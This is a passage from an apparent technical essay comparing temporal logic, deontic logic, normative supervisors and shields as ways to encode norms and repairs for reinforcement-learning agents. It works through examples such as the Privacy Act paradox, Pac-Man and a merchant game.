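The Privacy Act does not meet the first condition, because its ban on collecting medical information depends on the ban on collecting personal information. Adding a third rule to gentle murder, "if you kill brutally, confess", shows why the second condition is needed. A brutal killer who confesses weakly complies with the second and third rules taken together, since the confession makes up for the brutality. The same killer does not weakly comply once the ban on killing is included, because only killing gently makes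 up for breaching that ban. The primary obligation is therefore not redundant in this case.

The proposition also requires that the primary obligation not be the contrary-to-duty obligation for some other norm. Neufeld and colleagues do not state this condition, though they may take the word "primary" to imply it. With the three rules above, a gentle killer is weakly compliant. If we delete "if you kill, kill gently", nothing covers the breach of the ban any more, and the same killer is not compliant at all.

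Ordinary gentle murder, with its two rules, meets all these conditions. Its formula for weak compliance is G(*kill* → *gentle*), which permits Doe to kill his mother if he does it gently. Neufeld and colleagues reject this result because the second rule "should not give us license to murder", but they accept weak compliance for legal compensation.

I would not accept even that without a qualification.

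A driver who parks illegally and pays satisfies G(*park* → F *pay*) just as well as one who never parks there. The constraint therefore makes the fine a price for parking, and it does not express Governatori's remark that the repaired situation is less ideal than one with no violation.

### Three outcomes and two truth values

| What Doe does | G ¬*kill* | G(*kill* → *gentle*) |
|---|---|---|
| does not kill | true | true |
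| kills gently | false | true |
| kills brutally | false | false |

The formula for full compliance groups the gentle killing with the brutal one, and the formula for weak compliance groups the gentle killing with not killing. No single formula can separate all three outcomes, because a formula only divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that don't.

Together, the two formulas distinguish the outcomes, since each row of the table has a different pair of values. Such a pair can also still guide an agent after a violation. Once a driver has parked illegally, G ¬*park* is false whatever happens next, but the truth of G(*park* → F *pay*) still depends on whether the driver pays.

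However, the two formulas are not ranked until somebody adds an instruction such as "make G ¬*kill* true if you can, and otherwise at least make G(*kill* → *gentle*) true". The three formulas that Alechina and colleagues wrote for the Privacy Act also need an order, which comes from the names "fully compliant", "weakly compliant" and "violating", not from the formulas themselves.

Deontic logic can show what the order contributes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a semantics that the logician Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969, in which possible worlds are ranked from better to worse. The conditional obligation O(q|p) is true if q is true in all of the best worlds where p is true. We can treat Doe's three options as worlds, ranked in the order given above. The best world has no killing, so killing is forbidden. Among the worlds with a killing, the best has a gentle one, so if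 Doe kills, he ought to kill gently. If we swap the two worst worlds, the ban on killing remains true but the rule about gentleness becomes false. The rule about gentleness is therefore not redundant, because it depends on how the two worst worlds are ranked, which doesn't affect the ban.

Outcomes are harder to rank when there are more norms. Suppose a driver is subject to two bans, each with its own fine. The driver can obey each ban, break it and pay the fine, or break it and not pay, which makes nine combinations. Temporal formulas can specify each combination, but they cannot determine whether two offences with both fines paid are better or worse than one offence with the fine unpaid.

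### Compensation in a richer logic

Neufeld and colleagues suggest that linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which extends LTLf with regular expressions, may be better suited to norms because it can express weak compliance naturally. They cite work on monitoring business processes. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from that work in which a customer may not cancel an order after closing it, and must pay a supplement if they do.

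The constraint is G(*close* → ¬F *cancel*), and the compensation has the form "if this constraint is permanently violated, then F *pay*". To use "permanently violated" as a condition, they turn it into a formula:

1. They build an automaton for the constraint, which accepts the runs that satisfy it.
2. They change which states count as accepting, so that the automaton accepts every unfinished run that could still end up satisfying the constraint.
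3. They convert this automaton into a regular expression, which LDLf allows inside a formula.
4. They do the same for the negation of the constraint. The constraint is permanently violated when the run can still satisfy the negation but can no longer satisfy the constraint.

The resulting formula also accepts a supplement that the customer paid *before* cancelling. De Giacomo and colleagues consider this acceptable in many cases, but they add a version for cases where the payment must come afterwards. This version requires F *pay* to be true after *every* opening stretch of the run that contains the violation. Read literally, this is too strong, because all longer stretches also contain the violation. Another payment would always have to follow, however often the customer had already paid.

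The 2020 version of the work replaces "every" with "some", which gives the intended meaning. In that version, De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a customer who must not both cancel a registration and collect the ticket for it. A customer who does both must return the ticket afterwards. In their example, the customer pays, accepts the terms, cancels, collects the ticket anyway, and then returns it.

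| After the customer | Ban on doing both | Compensation formula |
|---|---|---|
| cancels | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| collects the ticket | permanently violated | temporarily violated |
| returns the ticket | permanently violated | permanently satisfied |

This record is useful because its last row shows that the customer broke the rule and made up for it, and the row above shows that something remains to be done.

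The example does not need LDLf, though. Since the customer does one thing at a time, LTLf can express the same compensation as

(F *collect* ∧ F *cancel*) → (F(*collect* ∧ F(*cancel* ∧ F *return*)) ∨ F(*cancel* ∧ F(*collect* ∧ F *return*))).

If a constraint has an LTLf formula, then "this constraint is permanently violated" has one too. By a classical result in automata theory, LTLf can express a property exactly when the smallest deterministic automaton for it is *counter-free*, meaning that repeating the same input never takes it round a cycle of two or more states. Step 2 changes only which states accept, not the moves between them, so it cannot introduce such a cycle. The 2014 report therefore seems too pessimistic in holding that, "roughly speaking", LTLf cannot in general describe the unfinished runs that may still satisfy one of its own formulas.

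LDLf can express some properties that LTLf cannot, such as "the driver has committed an even number of offences". It also provides a uniform way to make one constraint depend on the violation of another. De Giacomo and colleagues show that reasoning in LDLf has the same computational complexity as in LTLf. But LDLf cannot match each offence to its own payment when payments may come arbitrarily late, because its formulas, like those of LTLf, correspond to automata with a fixed number of states.

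LDLf does not supply the missing order either. On a completed run, the compensation formula is true both of a customer who never broke the rule and of one who broke it and returned the ticket. Like the formula for weak compliance, it does not distinguish these two outcomes. They differ in the table only because it has a separate column for the ban.

De Giacomo and colleagues also try to express a priority order directly in a formula. In their booking process, a customer who has paid must later collect the ticket. A customer who pays and then cancels can no longer satisfy both this duty and the ban on both cancelling and collecting. To give the ban priority, they use a formula that means "if the duty and the ban can no longer both be satisfied, then the ban must be". This formula is true of every run that satisfies the ban. It is false of every run that violates the ban, because the duty and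 the ban can then no longer both be satisfied. The formula is therefore equivalent to the ban alone, and a customer who pays but never cancels or collects the ticket satisfies it. The lower-priority duty has no effect, just like the rule about gentleness in Proposition 1.

LTL thus has trouble with repair mainly because a run can only satisfy or violate a formula. Its expressive power can fall short when every offence needs its own payment, but it is sufficient for gentle murder. G ¬*kill* is true of the runs without a killing, F *kill* ∧ G(*kill* → *gentle*) of those with at least one killing where every killing is gentle, and F(*kill* ∧ ¬*gentle*) of those with a brutal killing. These formulas don't rank the runs, so someone who thought a gentle killing worse than a brutal one could use the same three.

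## Would a deontic logic do better?

Temporal formulas can describe a repaired wrong but do not rank it, and they have no counterpart to "permitted". A logic with obligation and permission built in is not automatically a remedy, since Governatori concedes that the Privacy Act paradox "can be easily replicated" in Standard Deontic Logic.

### The paradox in Standard Deontic Logic

Standard Deontic Logic links each possible world to one or more worlds that count as legal relative to it. "p is obligatory" means that p is true in all of those worlds, and "p is permitted" means that p is true in at least one.

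Governatori counts a firm as being in a legal situation under the Privacy Act if it collects personal information without a court order and then destroys it unread. The firm collects personal information in a legal situation, so collecting it is permitted, and by Section 3 so is collecting medical information. An obligation operator doesn't prevent this, because the problem comes from which situations count as legal.

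We could count a situation as legal only if it contains no violation. Without a court order, A and D are then correctly forbidden, but this approach fails for Section 2. A firm that has already collected the information ought to destroy it, so B would have to be true in every legal world, but those worlds contain no illegally collected information to destroy. In Standard Deontic Logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Destroying illegally collected information implies having collected it, so if B is obligatory, A is both obligatory and forbidden. In this logic, two contradictory obligations imply that everything is obligatory.

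Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, describe the same contradiction in a well-known puzzle about a holiday cottage. The cottage must not have a fence. If it has one, the fence must be white. As an exception, a cottage by the sea may have a fence. A white fence is a fence, so the second rule contradicts the first. They warn against resolving this by reading the second rule as another exception ("there may be a fence if it is white"), because the white fence would then no longer be undesirable. Reading the Privacy Act the same way would permit firms to collect any personal information that they later destroy, and Section 3 would extend that permission to medical information.

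Hansson's ranking of worlds, which handled gentle murder, also avoids both failures here. Permission depends only on the best worlds, in which the firm collects nothing, while the duty to destroy depends on the best of the worlds in which it has collected something. But somebody has to supply the ranking, and they can't place the worlds with medical information correctly until they have worked out how Section 3 depends on Section 1. The Act needs a logic that can derive this dependence.

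### Rules that give way

Defeasible deontic logic was designed for rules with exceptions. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, distinguishes strict rules, which always hold; defeasible rules, which hold unless something defeats them; and defeaters, which establish nothing themselves but can block a defeasible rule. This makes defeaters a natural way to write strong permissions. A priority order settles conflicts between rules.

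The Privacy Act needs three defeasible rules and one defeater:

- R1: A is forbidden.
- R2 (defeater): if C, then A is allowed.
- R3: if A is forbidden and A happens, B is obligatory.
- R4: if A is forbidden, D is forbidden.

To prove that A is forbidden, the theorem prover searches for a rule with that conclusion whose conditions are met. It then checks that every rule with the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. If there is no court order, R2 does not apply and the prohibition stands. A court order makes R2 apply and block R1, so the prohibition can no longer be proved and R4 lacks the premise it needs.

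R4 resembles N3, the LTL formula whose condition the firm could make false by misbehaving. But the condition of R4 is that A is *forbidden*, and this remains provable after the firm has done A. Neufeld defines a violation as a case where something is provably obligatory and not provably true. Treating each case as a single situation gives the following results:

| Facts | What the rules require | Violations |
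|---|---|---|
| no C, nothing collected | not A, not D | 0 |
| no C, A, B | not A, B, not D | 1 |
| no C, A, no B | not A, B, not D | 2 |
| no C, D | not A, not D | 1 |
| no C, A, B, D | not A, B, not D | 2 |
| C, A, D | nothing | 0 |

The fifth row is the disputed case, in which collecting medical information counts as a violation. An exception for consent would require one more defeater, and R4 would extend that exception to medical information.

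However, the number of violations is a poor guide to whether a violation has been repaired. A firm that collects personal information and destroys it has one violation, as does a firm that collects only medical information, but Governatori's table lists the first as weakly compliant and the second as not compliant. The rules make B obligatory after A, but they don't express that B makes up for A. Expressing that requires something like the connective ⊗, which Governatori took from an earlier logic of violations developed with Antonino Rotolo.

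A logic can have operators called "obligatory" and "forbidden" and still get R4 wrong. Hatschka and colleagues write norms in answer set programming, where a programmer states rules and a solver looks for sets of statements that satisfy them. In their encoding, no solution may contain both a prohibition and the forbidden act. If it is given that the firm collects personal information, the solver has to drop the prohibition of A and accept a penalty. A version of R4 that depends on this prohibition then has no effect, so D is no longer forbidden. The paradox returns in a system designed to resolve deontic paradoxes because the norm disappears when somebody breaks it, as it does in LTL. Hatschka and colleagues avoid this in their own examples by making the secondary duty depend on the act instead of the prohibition.

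### LTL with permissions added

Another option is to keep LTL and add what it lacks. *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance* (Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues, 2008) does this for the US rules on blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, another exempts donations of source plasma, and a third specifies which kind of kit to use for the required test.

An engineer preparing the first two rules for LTL would normally combine them into a single obligation to test all donations except source plasma. Dinesh and colleagues advise against this because the full text of the first rule has six exceptions, which other statements qualify in turn, and the combined obligation can be exponentially longer than the original rules.

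Instead, they label each statement as an obligation or a permission and let statements refer to one another. The Privacy Act's prohibitions would look like this:

- 1 (obligation): unless statement 2 allows A, not A.
- 2 (permission): if C, then A.
- 3 (obligation): unless statement 2 allows A, not D.

A program goes through the run and, at each state where a statement's condition is true, attaches the statement's conclusion as a note. At a state with a court order, statement 2 produces the note "A", whether or not the firm collects anything. "Statement 2 allows A" is true if A follows from the notes that statement 2 has produced. No run can violate a permission, so permissions matter only through references such as "Statement 2 allows A".

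In the disputed run there is never a court order, so statement 2 produces no notes, and collecting personal information doesn't change that. Statement 3 therefore forbids the medical collection at t1, and the run fails. The notes store the legal status of an act separately from the act, a distinction that G and F could not express.

This approach takes extra computation, because checking whether something follows from the notes means deciding LTL validity. That problem is coNP-complete if the notes use only "always" and "eventually", and PSPACE-complete if they also use "until", so no efficient general method is known for either. Dinesh and colleagues found that in the blood bank rules they could usually replace these checks with ones that need less computation. Their logic also cannot express nested norms such as "you are required to allow x".

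An obligation to repair a violation is treated like any other. We can add a fourth obligation, to destroy illegally collected information, but a run conforms only if it satisfies every obligation, and a firm that destroys the information still fails statement 1. An inspector could see from the list of broken statements that this firm did better than one that kept the information, but both runs get the same overall verdict.

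### Violations with dates and repairs

Branching-time logics can describe options that nobody takes, and some represent norms by marking the tree of possible futures. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) marks steps from one state to the next as forbidden. Deleting all the forbidden steps shows what happens if everyone complies, and deleting only some agents' forbidden steps shows what happens if the others do not. In one example, four agents share a printer, two scanners and three computers, and the norm is to release equipment after using it. Everyone gets what they need as long as the first two agents and at least one of the others comply. Such results are useful to a designer who expects some disobedience. But Ågotnes and colleagues deliberately leave out sanctions, since their question does not require them, and a forbidden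 step has the same status whatever the agent does next.

The logic in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) records who violated which norm and when, and whether the violation has since been repaired or punished. In the paper's example, one norm forbids dropping litter in a public square, and picking it up counts as the repair. Violating this norm activates a second one, which requires the litterer to pick up the litter before leaving the square or pay a fine. Further norms require bystanders to rebuke the litterer, and others to rebuke bystanders who stay silent.

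For the Privacy Act, one norm would forbid A while there is no court order, with B as the repair, and another would forbid D under the same condition, with no repair. In the disputed run, the firm violates both norms at t1. At t2 the first violation is repaired and the second remains unrepaired, which agrees with Governatori's table. The logic also compares the number of repairs with the number of violations not yet repaired, so a single fine cannot repair three parking offences, although it could under the LTL formula.

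Permission is the weak point, because this version of the Act again replaces "permitted to collect personal information" with "has a court order". Making the second norm depend on the prohibition of A instead would cause another problem. Mellema and Dignum define an act as forbidden if the agent's doing it *implies* a violation in every next state, and they use the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. Taken literally, this definition forbids every act that an agent does not perform. A firm with a court order that collects only medical information would then be breaking the law. Mellema and Dignum acknowledge that their definitions inherit the familiar problems of this conditional.

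Their treatment of deadlines also has the odd consequence that a tenant is not obliged to pay June's rent until May's rent is paid or its deadline has passed. They leave open whether any algorithm can decide which formulas of the logic are valid.

### Duties that come from rewards

Logics of agency have an operator for what an agent "sees to", meaning what its choice guarantees whatever else happens. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies such a logic to learning agents. An agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal policy, meaning every policy with the highest expected reward, guarantees p. The statement p can include a probability, as in "the agent avoids the playground with probability at least 0.75".

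This makes duties easy to check. A program finds the optimal policy, removes every action the policy does not choose, and tests whether p holds in what remains. On a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, the reported checks took 20 to 25 seconds.

However, this definition also makes duties depend on the reward. Suppose a firm's agent earns five points for collecting personal information and loses none for doing so illegally. The optimal policy is to collect it, so the agent *ought* to collect it, with or without a court order. A designer would have to build the duties in the Privacy Act into the reward before the definition could produce them.

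The experiments avoid this by adding the duty separately from the reward, which stays unchanged. A drone carrying hazardous biological material to a hospital earns 10 points there and loses 1 point everywhere else. The wind blows it off course 30% of the time, and the shortest route passes a playground. The researchers adjust the policy in small steps. When the probability of avoiding the playground is below 0.75, they increase that probability; otherwise, they increase the expected reward. The drone ends up close to the required probability with an expected reward of almost 120, compared with 142 for the unconstrained policy.

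A formula of probabilistic temporal logic constrains the drone here, and the obligation operator in front of the formula has no effect on the algorithm. The successor paper, *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, acknowledges this. Its main theorem, that the new algorithm reaches a local optimum, does not use the formal treatment of agency. The paper connects the constraint to obligation by positing a second, implicit reward under which complying is optimal. As a way of training agents, this work is closer to the temporal-logic approach than its criticism of LTL suggests. The deontic part is more useful for checking what an agent's reward already commits it to.

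### A supervisor for a learning agent

The normative supervisor puts defeasible deontic logic to work while an agent acts. Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced it in 2021. At each step:

1. A translator turns the labels of the current state into facts and combines them with the rules.
2. A theorem prover derives which obligations and prohibitions are in force.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the remaining action that it values most.
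4. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor counts the rules that each action conflicts with and keeps the actions with the fewest conflicts.

The fourth step gives the agent crude guidance where a plain temporal constraint gives none. Without further weights, breaking one serious rule counts as better than breaking two trivial ones.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, tested the supervisor on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player normally gains 200 points for eating a ghost. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent and state that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. No norm directly bans eating ghosts, so the prover has to derive the ban from these. During training, some agents also received a penalty for each forbidden action.

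| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| reward and norms | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| reward and norms | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The agent in the second row gets the supervisor only after training. It never eats a ghost, but it plays badly because it learned a strategy that it may no longer use. Neufeld compares the agent to a self-driving car that plans a route through a private road and learns only on arrival that it may not enter. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must break one rule or the other. Learning from the norms in training lets the agent plan around them, and the last row has the best results overall.

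Neufeld then added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost. The agents trained on reward and norms went back to winning 68.5% of games and eating 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as the agent without norms. Adding the permission required one new rule and no change to the duty of benevolence.

Running a theorem prover at every step is slow. In 2024 Neufeld replaced it with a precomputed table that gives the number of violations for each action under each combination of relevant labels. Building the table for a small game took about half a second, and the time for 3,000 rounds of training fell from 4.5 seconds to 0.02. But the table has the same drawbacks as deontic rules compiled into an LTL formula, including that it doesn't preserve the reasons behind each verdict. Neufeld suggests running the prover again whenever a violation occurs, to produce a report.

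Hatschka and colleagues used their answer set solver in place of the prover. On a larger Pac-Man board where eating any ghost was forbidden, average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds, and Pac-Man ate slightly fewer ghosts.

### Duties that take time

The supervisor judges one state and one action at a time, which works better for a ban on eating ghosts than for the Privacy Act. In the disputed run, the firm collects the information at t1 and destroys it at t2. At t1 the prover derives that B is obligatory but does not find B, so it reports a violation before the firm has had time to act. At t2, A is no longer true, so R3 does not apply and the destruction fulfils no duty. The table of violations above is correct only because it treats the whole episode as one situation. An engineer could add a label for "holds illegally collected information", but if the firm had thirty days to destroy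 the information, the supervisor would still report a violation on each of the first twenty-nine. Neufeld accepts that the supervisor cannot handle temporal obligations and leaves them to future work.

Hatschka and colleagues met the same difficulty with a rule that allows Pac-Man to eat the orange ghost once it has eaten a ghost. Their solver has no memory, so the program has to pass it a reminder at every later step. They also give the example "See to it that the child stays dry", which may mean keeping the child indoors before it starts to rain. They write that an extension with temporal logic may be preferable for such duties.

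Logicians have been combining temporal and deontic logic for some time. A 2007 study of deadlines by Governatori and colleagues used a temporal version of defeasible logic, and *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) combines time, obligation and agency. In such a logic, one could give the firm thirty days to destroy the information and still derive from the ban on collecting it that the firm may not collect medical information. An LTL formula can express the deadline but can't support the derivation, while the supervisor can make the derivation but can't handle the deadline.

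## What does a learning agent do with a constraint it cannot keep?

Engineers have well-developed methods for making an agent satisfy an LTL formula, which is a large part of LTL's appeal. These methods work best when the agent has a good chance of satisfying the formula. But sometimes an agent cannot avoid breaking a norm, and then how badly it breaks the norm and what it does next both matter.

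### From a formula to a policy

Suppose a delivery robot moves around a grid and must stay out of cells labelled *danger*. The formula is G ¬*danger*. Neufeld and colleagues describe the standard method, which has three steps:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton. For G ¬*danger* the automaton needs only the states *clean* and *broken*, like the one for the speed limit.
2. The program pairs each state of the labelled MDP with each state of the automaton. The result is a *product MDP*, whose states are pairs such as (home, *clean*). When the robot moves, the environment determines the new cell, and the labels of that cell determine the new automaton state.
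3. An algorithm looks for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

Pairing the current cell with the automaton state lets the robot's policy depend on what the robot has already done. Suppose it may enter a laboratory only after cleaning its wheels. The current cell doesn't show whether it has cleaned them, but the automaton state does. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the product states as the minimum information the agent needs to learn an optimal safe policy.

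For G ¬*danger*, the probability of satisfying the formula is one minus the probability of ever reaching a pair that contains *broken*. Formulas such as G F *market* ("the robot visits the market again and again") are harder, because no finite part of a run shows whether they hold. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) explains the usual solution. Whether the automaton accepts a run depends on which of its states recur for ever. The program finds the regions of the product MDP where the robot can stay for ever and meet that condition, then maximizes the probability of reaching one of them.

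This calculation uses the transition probabilities, which a learning agent typically doesn't know. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) cites a result that learning is intractable for almost all LTL objectives under the default semantics, but reports progress with relaxed versions. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow temporal specifications, still defines an optimal policy as one that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

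### Filtering actions with a shield

A shield instead limits which actions the agent can carry out, while the agent keeps learning from its ordinary reward. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute the *risk* of each action in each state, which is the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. An engineer chooses a threshold, such as 0.05, and the shield treats any action with a higher risk as unsafe. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

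In one of their tests, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava and has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept their distance from the lava and earned high rewards early in training. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

The threshold applies to each action separately, so risks can add up. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, gives an example in which the risk of harm within four steps must not exceed 0.1. The agent can stay within that limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. But the shield allows the action at every step, because the agent could always be careful from then on. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by giving each step its own share of the total allowed risk.

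### A road through a forbidden cell

Now suppose the robot has to deliver a parcel to a market, and the only road from its home crosses a forbidden cell. After that cell the road forks. The short branch runs through nine more forbidden cells, and the long branch through twelve ordinary ones. The robot earns 20 points at the market and loses 1 point for every move.

| What the robot does | Forbidden cells entered | G ¬*danger* | F *market* ∧ G ¬*danger* | Points |
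|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays at home | 0 | true | false | 0 |
| takes the long branch | 1 | false | false | 6 |
| takes the short branch | 10 | false | false | 9 |

If the formula is G ¬*danger*, the robot can satisfy it with certainty by staying at home, so the standard method chooses that policy and the parcel never arrives. If the engineer adds the delivery to the formula, every policy satisfies it with probability zero. The same happens with G ¬*danger* alone if the robot cannot stay at home. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that the standard method then cannot distinguish between policies, since the maximum probability is zero and they all achieve it. If the engineer uses points to break the tie, the robot takes the short branch and enters ten forbidden cells to gain three points.

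In the product MDP, when the agent first enters a forbidden cell, the automaton moves into its trap state, *broken*. From there, every action has zero probability of leading to success.

The problem can also arise when the robot has a good chance of complying. Suppose a ferry takes the robot around all the forbidden cells, but on 30% of trips the wind drives it ashore in the first one. The best policy is to take the ferry, which satisfies the formula with probability 0.7. What the robot does after being driven ashore doesn't change that probability, so the short branch is as good as the long one.

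A strict shield does not solve the problem. If the robot can wait at home, waiting has a risk of 0 and leaving has a risk of 1, so the shield keeps it there. Only a threshold of 1 would let the robot leave, and a shield with that threshold blocks nothing. If the robot cannot wait, it has no safe action. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it is then formally impossible to compute a shield, and the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement if possible. If an agent reaches such a state while running, the article suggests a fallback, such as braking, landing, or taking the safest action available. Pranger and Könighofer's tool takes the safest action available.

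How well this fallback works depends on what the shield's model records. Suppose it records only the robot's current cell and allows the robot to leave a forbidden one. At the fork, the long branch has a risk of 0 and the short branch has a risk of 1, so the shield blocks the short branch and the robot enters only one forbidden cell. But if the engineer computes the shield on the product MDP, the automaton is already in *broken* at the fork. Both branches then have a risk of 1, so the fallback allows both. The shield works better without a record of the violation, much as G ¬*speeding* became informative again when we evaluated it from a later state.

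Goodall and Belardinelli use the product MDP. Their safety guarantee assumes that a backup policy can keep the risk below the chosen limit from every starting state, but no policy can do this for a robot that has to leave home. The backup policy also wouldn't favour the long branch, because its training penalises all runs that contain a violation equally.

### The merchant and the trees

Neufeld and colleagues tested both norms the agent can keep and norms it can't in the 2022 merchant game. Some forest cells contain trees or rocks, from which the merchant can extract wood or ore and then pick it up. Bandits attack in the dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them, hand over its goods, or try to escape, though escape always fails in the version tested. The merchant cannot step straight back into the cell it just left. It earns rewards for extracting and picking up resources and for delivering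 them to the market.

The environmental rules came in two versions. In the simpler one, only picking up wood counts as deforestation, and a merchant with no wood may pick some up. The resulting constraint is

G((*at wood* ∧ *has wood*) → ¬(*at wood* ∧ X *at collected*)).

Here *at collected* means that the merchant is in a cell where it has just picked something up, so the formula prevents a merchant who already has wood from picking up more. On the best route that satisfies the formula, the merchant still cuts down trees whose wood it may not take, because extracting wood earns a small reward and no rule in this version forbids it.

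In the stricter version discussed earlier, cutting down a tree also counts as deforestation, and the best route takes wood from only one tree. In both versions, the route matches the normative supervisor's. LTL could handle the exception because the merchant always had a way to comply.

### The merchant and the bandits

The "pacifist" rules are harder to keep:

- Stay out of dangerous areas.
- If you are in a dangerous area, negotiate. (Handing over your goods counts as negotiating.)

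For full compliance, the algorithm produced a formula with four parts, one for each combination of goods the merchant might be carrying in a dangerous area. Together they are equivalent to G ¬*danger*. If the merchant leaves its home area, it eventually has to enter a dangerous one, so it has to stay at home. The duty to negotiate has no effect, as Proposition 1 predicts.

For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues removed the ban on entering dangerous areas and ran the algorithm again. This gave a formula equivalent to

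G(*danger* → (¬*empty* ∧ X *empty*)).

The formula requires that whenever the merchant is in danger, it has goods in that state and none in the next. It does not discourage the merchant from entering a dangerous area with goods, and the best route leads through both dangerous areas.

| Method | Dangerous area the merchant has to cross | Dangerous area it could avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | stays at home | stays at home |
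| Weak compliance | enters and hands over its goods | enters and hands over its goods |
| Normative supervisor | enters and hands over its goods | goes around |

Only the supervisor produced the intended route. As with the environmental rules, Neufeld and colleagues chose the LTL routes by hand, so the study compares what the formulas allow with what the supervisor did. A better learning algorithm would not have helped, since neither pacifist formula selects the intended route. The study does not show what a shield with a fallback would have done.

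Pranger and Könighofer's tool, which extends Tempest, the shielding software that was unfinished in 2022, suggests an answer. A shield that checked many steps ahead would keep the merchant at home, where the risk is zero, but one that checked only one step ahead would let it leave, because the first step is harmless. Once every available move led into danger, the fallback would let the merchant enter, and the shield would later steer it around the area it could avoid. The merchant would then have followed the intended route, but with no duty to hand over its goods.

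The supervisor seems to have succeeded for a similar reason, since it evaluates only one action at a time. A supervisor that looked further ahead and minimized violations would also have kept the merchant at home, since neither pacifist rule requires trading. The intended route depends on judging that reaching the market is worth one violation, and neither the LTL formula nor the norms include that judgement.

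### Describing an action by its effects

All these formulas describe actions indirectly, because the study attaches its labels to states. Handing over goods, for example, becomes "has goods, then has none". Neufeld and colleagues warn that a single formula may miss some of the changes an action can cause, and may also cover other actions that cause the same change.

An overly broad description makes a prohibition too strict, as in the earlier case of the merchant walking to cut wood. It also makes an obligation too easy to fulfil, because something else can satisfy it by accident. If the merchant dropped all its goods into a river during an attack, this would count as negotiating under the formula for weak compliance.

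That formula also has a timing problem. After handing over its goods, the merchant is still in the same cell and has nothing left. If the label *danger* is still true there, the merchant has violated the formula by doing its duty, because the formula requires it to have goods whenever it is in danger. The formula works only if the label disappears once the bandits have the goods. Even then, a merchant that enters a dangerous area empty-handed violates the formula at once.

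The simplest solution is to label actions as well as states. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), which is about learning with several objectives at once, attaches labels to state-action pairs. The ban on cutting down a tree while carrying wood can then be written as G((*at tree* ∧ *has wood*) → ¬*cut*), which doesn't affect walking. The difficulty therefore came from the choice of labels, not from LTL.

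### Planning for the smallest violation

For cases where an agent cannot satisfy every formula at once, *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) gives each formula a reward and looks for the behaviour whose satisfied formulas have the highest total reward. In the delivery example, an engineer could make F *market* worth more than G ¬*danger*, and the robot would then leave home. But a branch with one entry into *danger* would earn the same total as a branch with ten, because both satisfy F *market* and violate G ¬*danger*.

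Kasenberg and Scheutz handle constraints the agent cannot keep by letting it suspend a norm for one step at a time. Each norm consists of an LTL formula and a weight. At every step, the agent chooses which norms to keep and which to suspend. If it suspends a norm, the norm's automaton ignores the new labels and stays in its current state, and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the weight. A *discount factor* slightly below one makes later penalties count for less. The algorithm looks for a policy that satisfies all the formulas, apart from the suspended steps, with the lowest expected penalty.

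In the delivery example, the robot suspends G ¬*danger* each time it enters a forbidden cell, so the automaton never reaches *broken*. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for the short branch is almost ten times that for the long one, so the robot takes the long branch. It can't avoid the penalty by staying at home, because suspending F *market* only leaves that automaton in the state where a visit to the market is still required.

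Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to yourself (200), do not injure people or let them come to harm (40,000), and do not talk to people while they are speaking (5).

| Situation | What the robot does | Main comparison of costs |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but will soon evaporate | waits | 2.97 for waiting, 200 for vacuuming |
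| Broken glass would injure a person, and the robot can't give a warning | vacuums up the glass and damages itself | 200 for vacuuming, at least 5,001 for ignoring it |
| The robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone | interrupts the call and then leaves the glass on the floor | 103.96 for warning, 200 for vacuuming |

In the last decision, the discount factor determines which norm the robot breaks, although it has nothing to do with the norms. Leaving the glass on the floor violates the cleaning norm at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, these violations add up to a discounted total of only 100, or 1/(1 − 0.99). With a factor of 0.999, the total would be 1,000, and the robot would do better to vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

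The method also requires known transition probabilities, so the robot plans its behaviour instead of learning it. The time and memory required grow exponentially with the number of norms. With twenty norms, the robot has more than a million combinations of "keep" and "suspend" to consider at every step.

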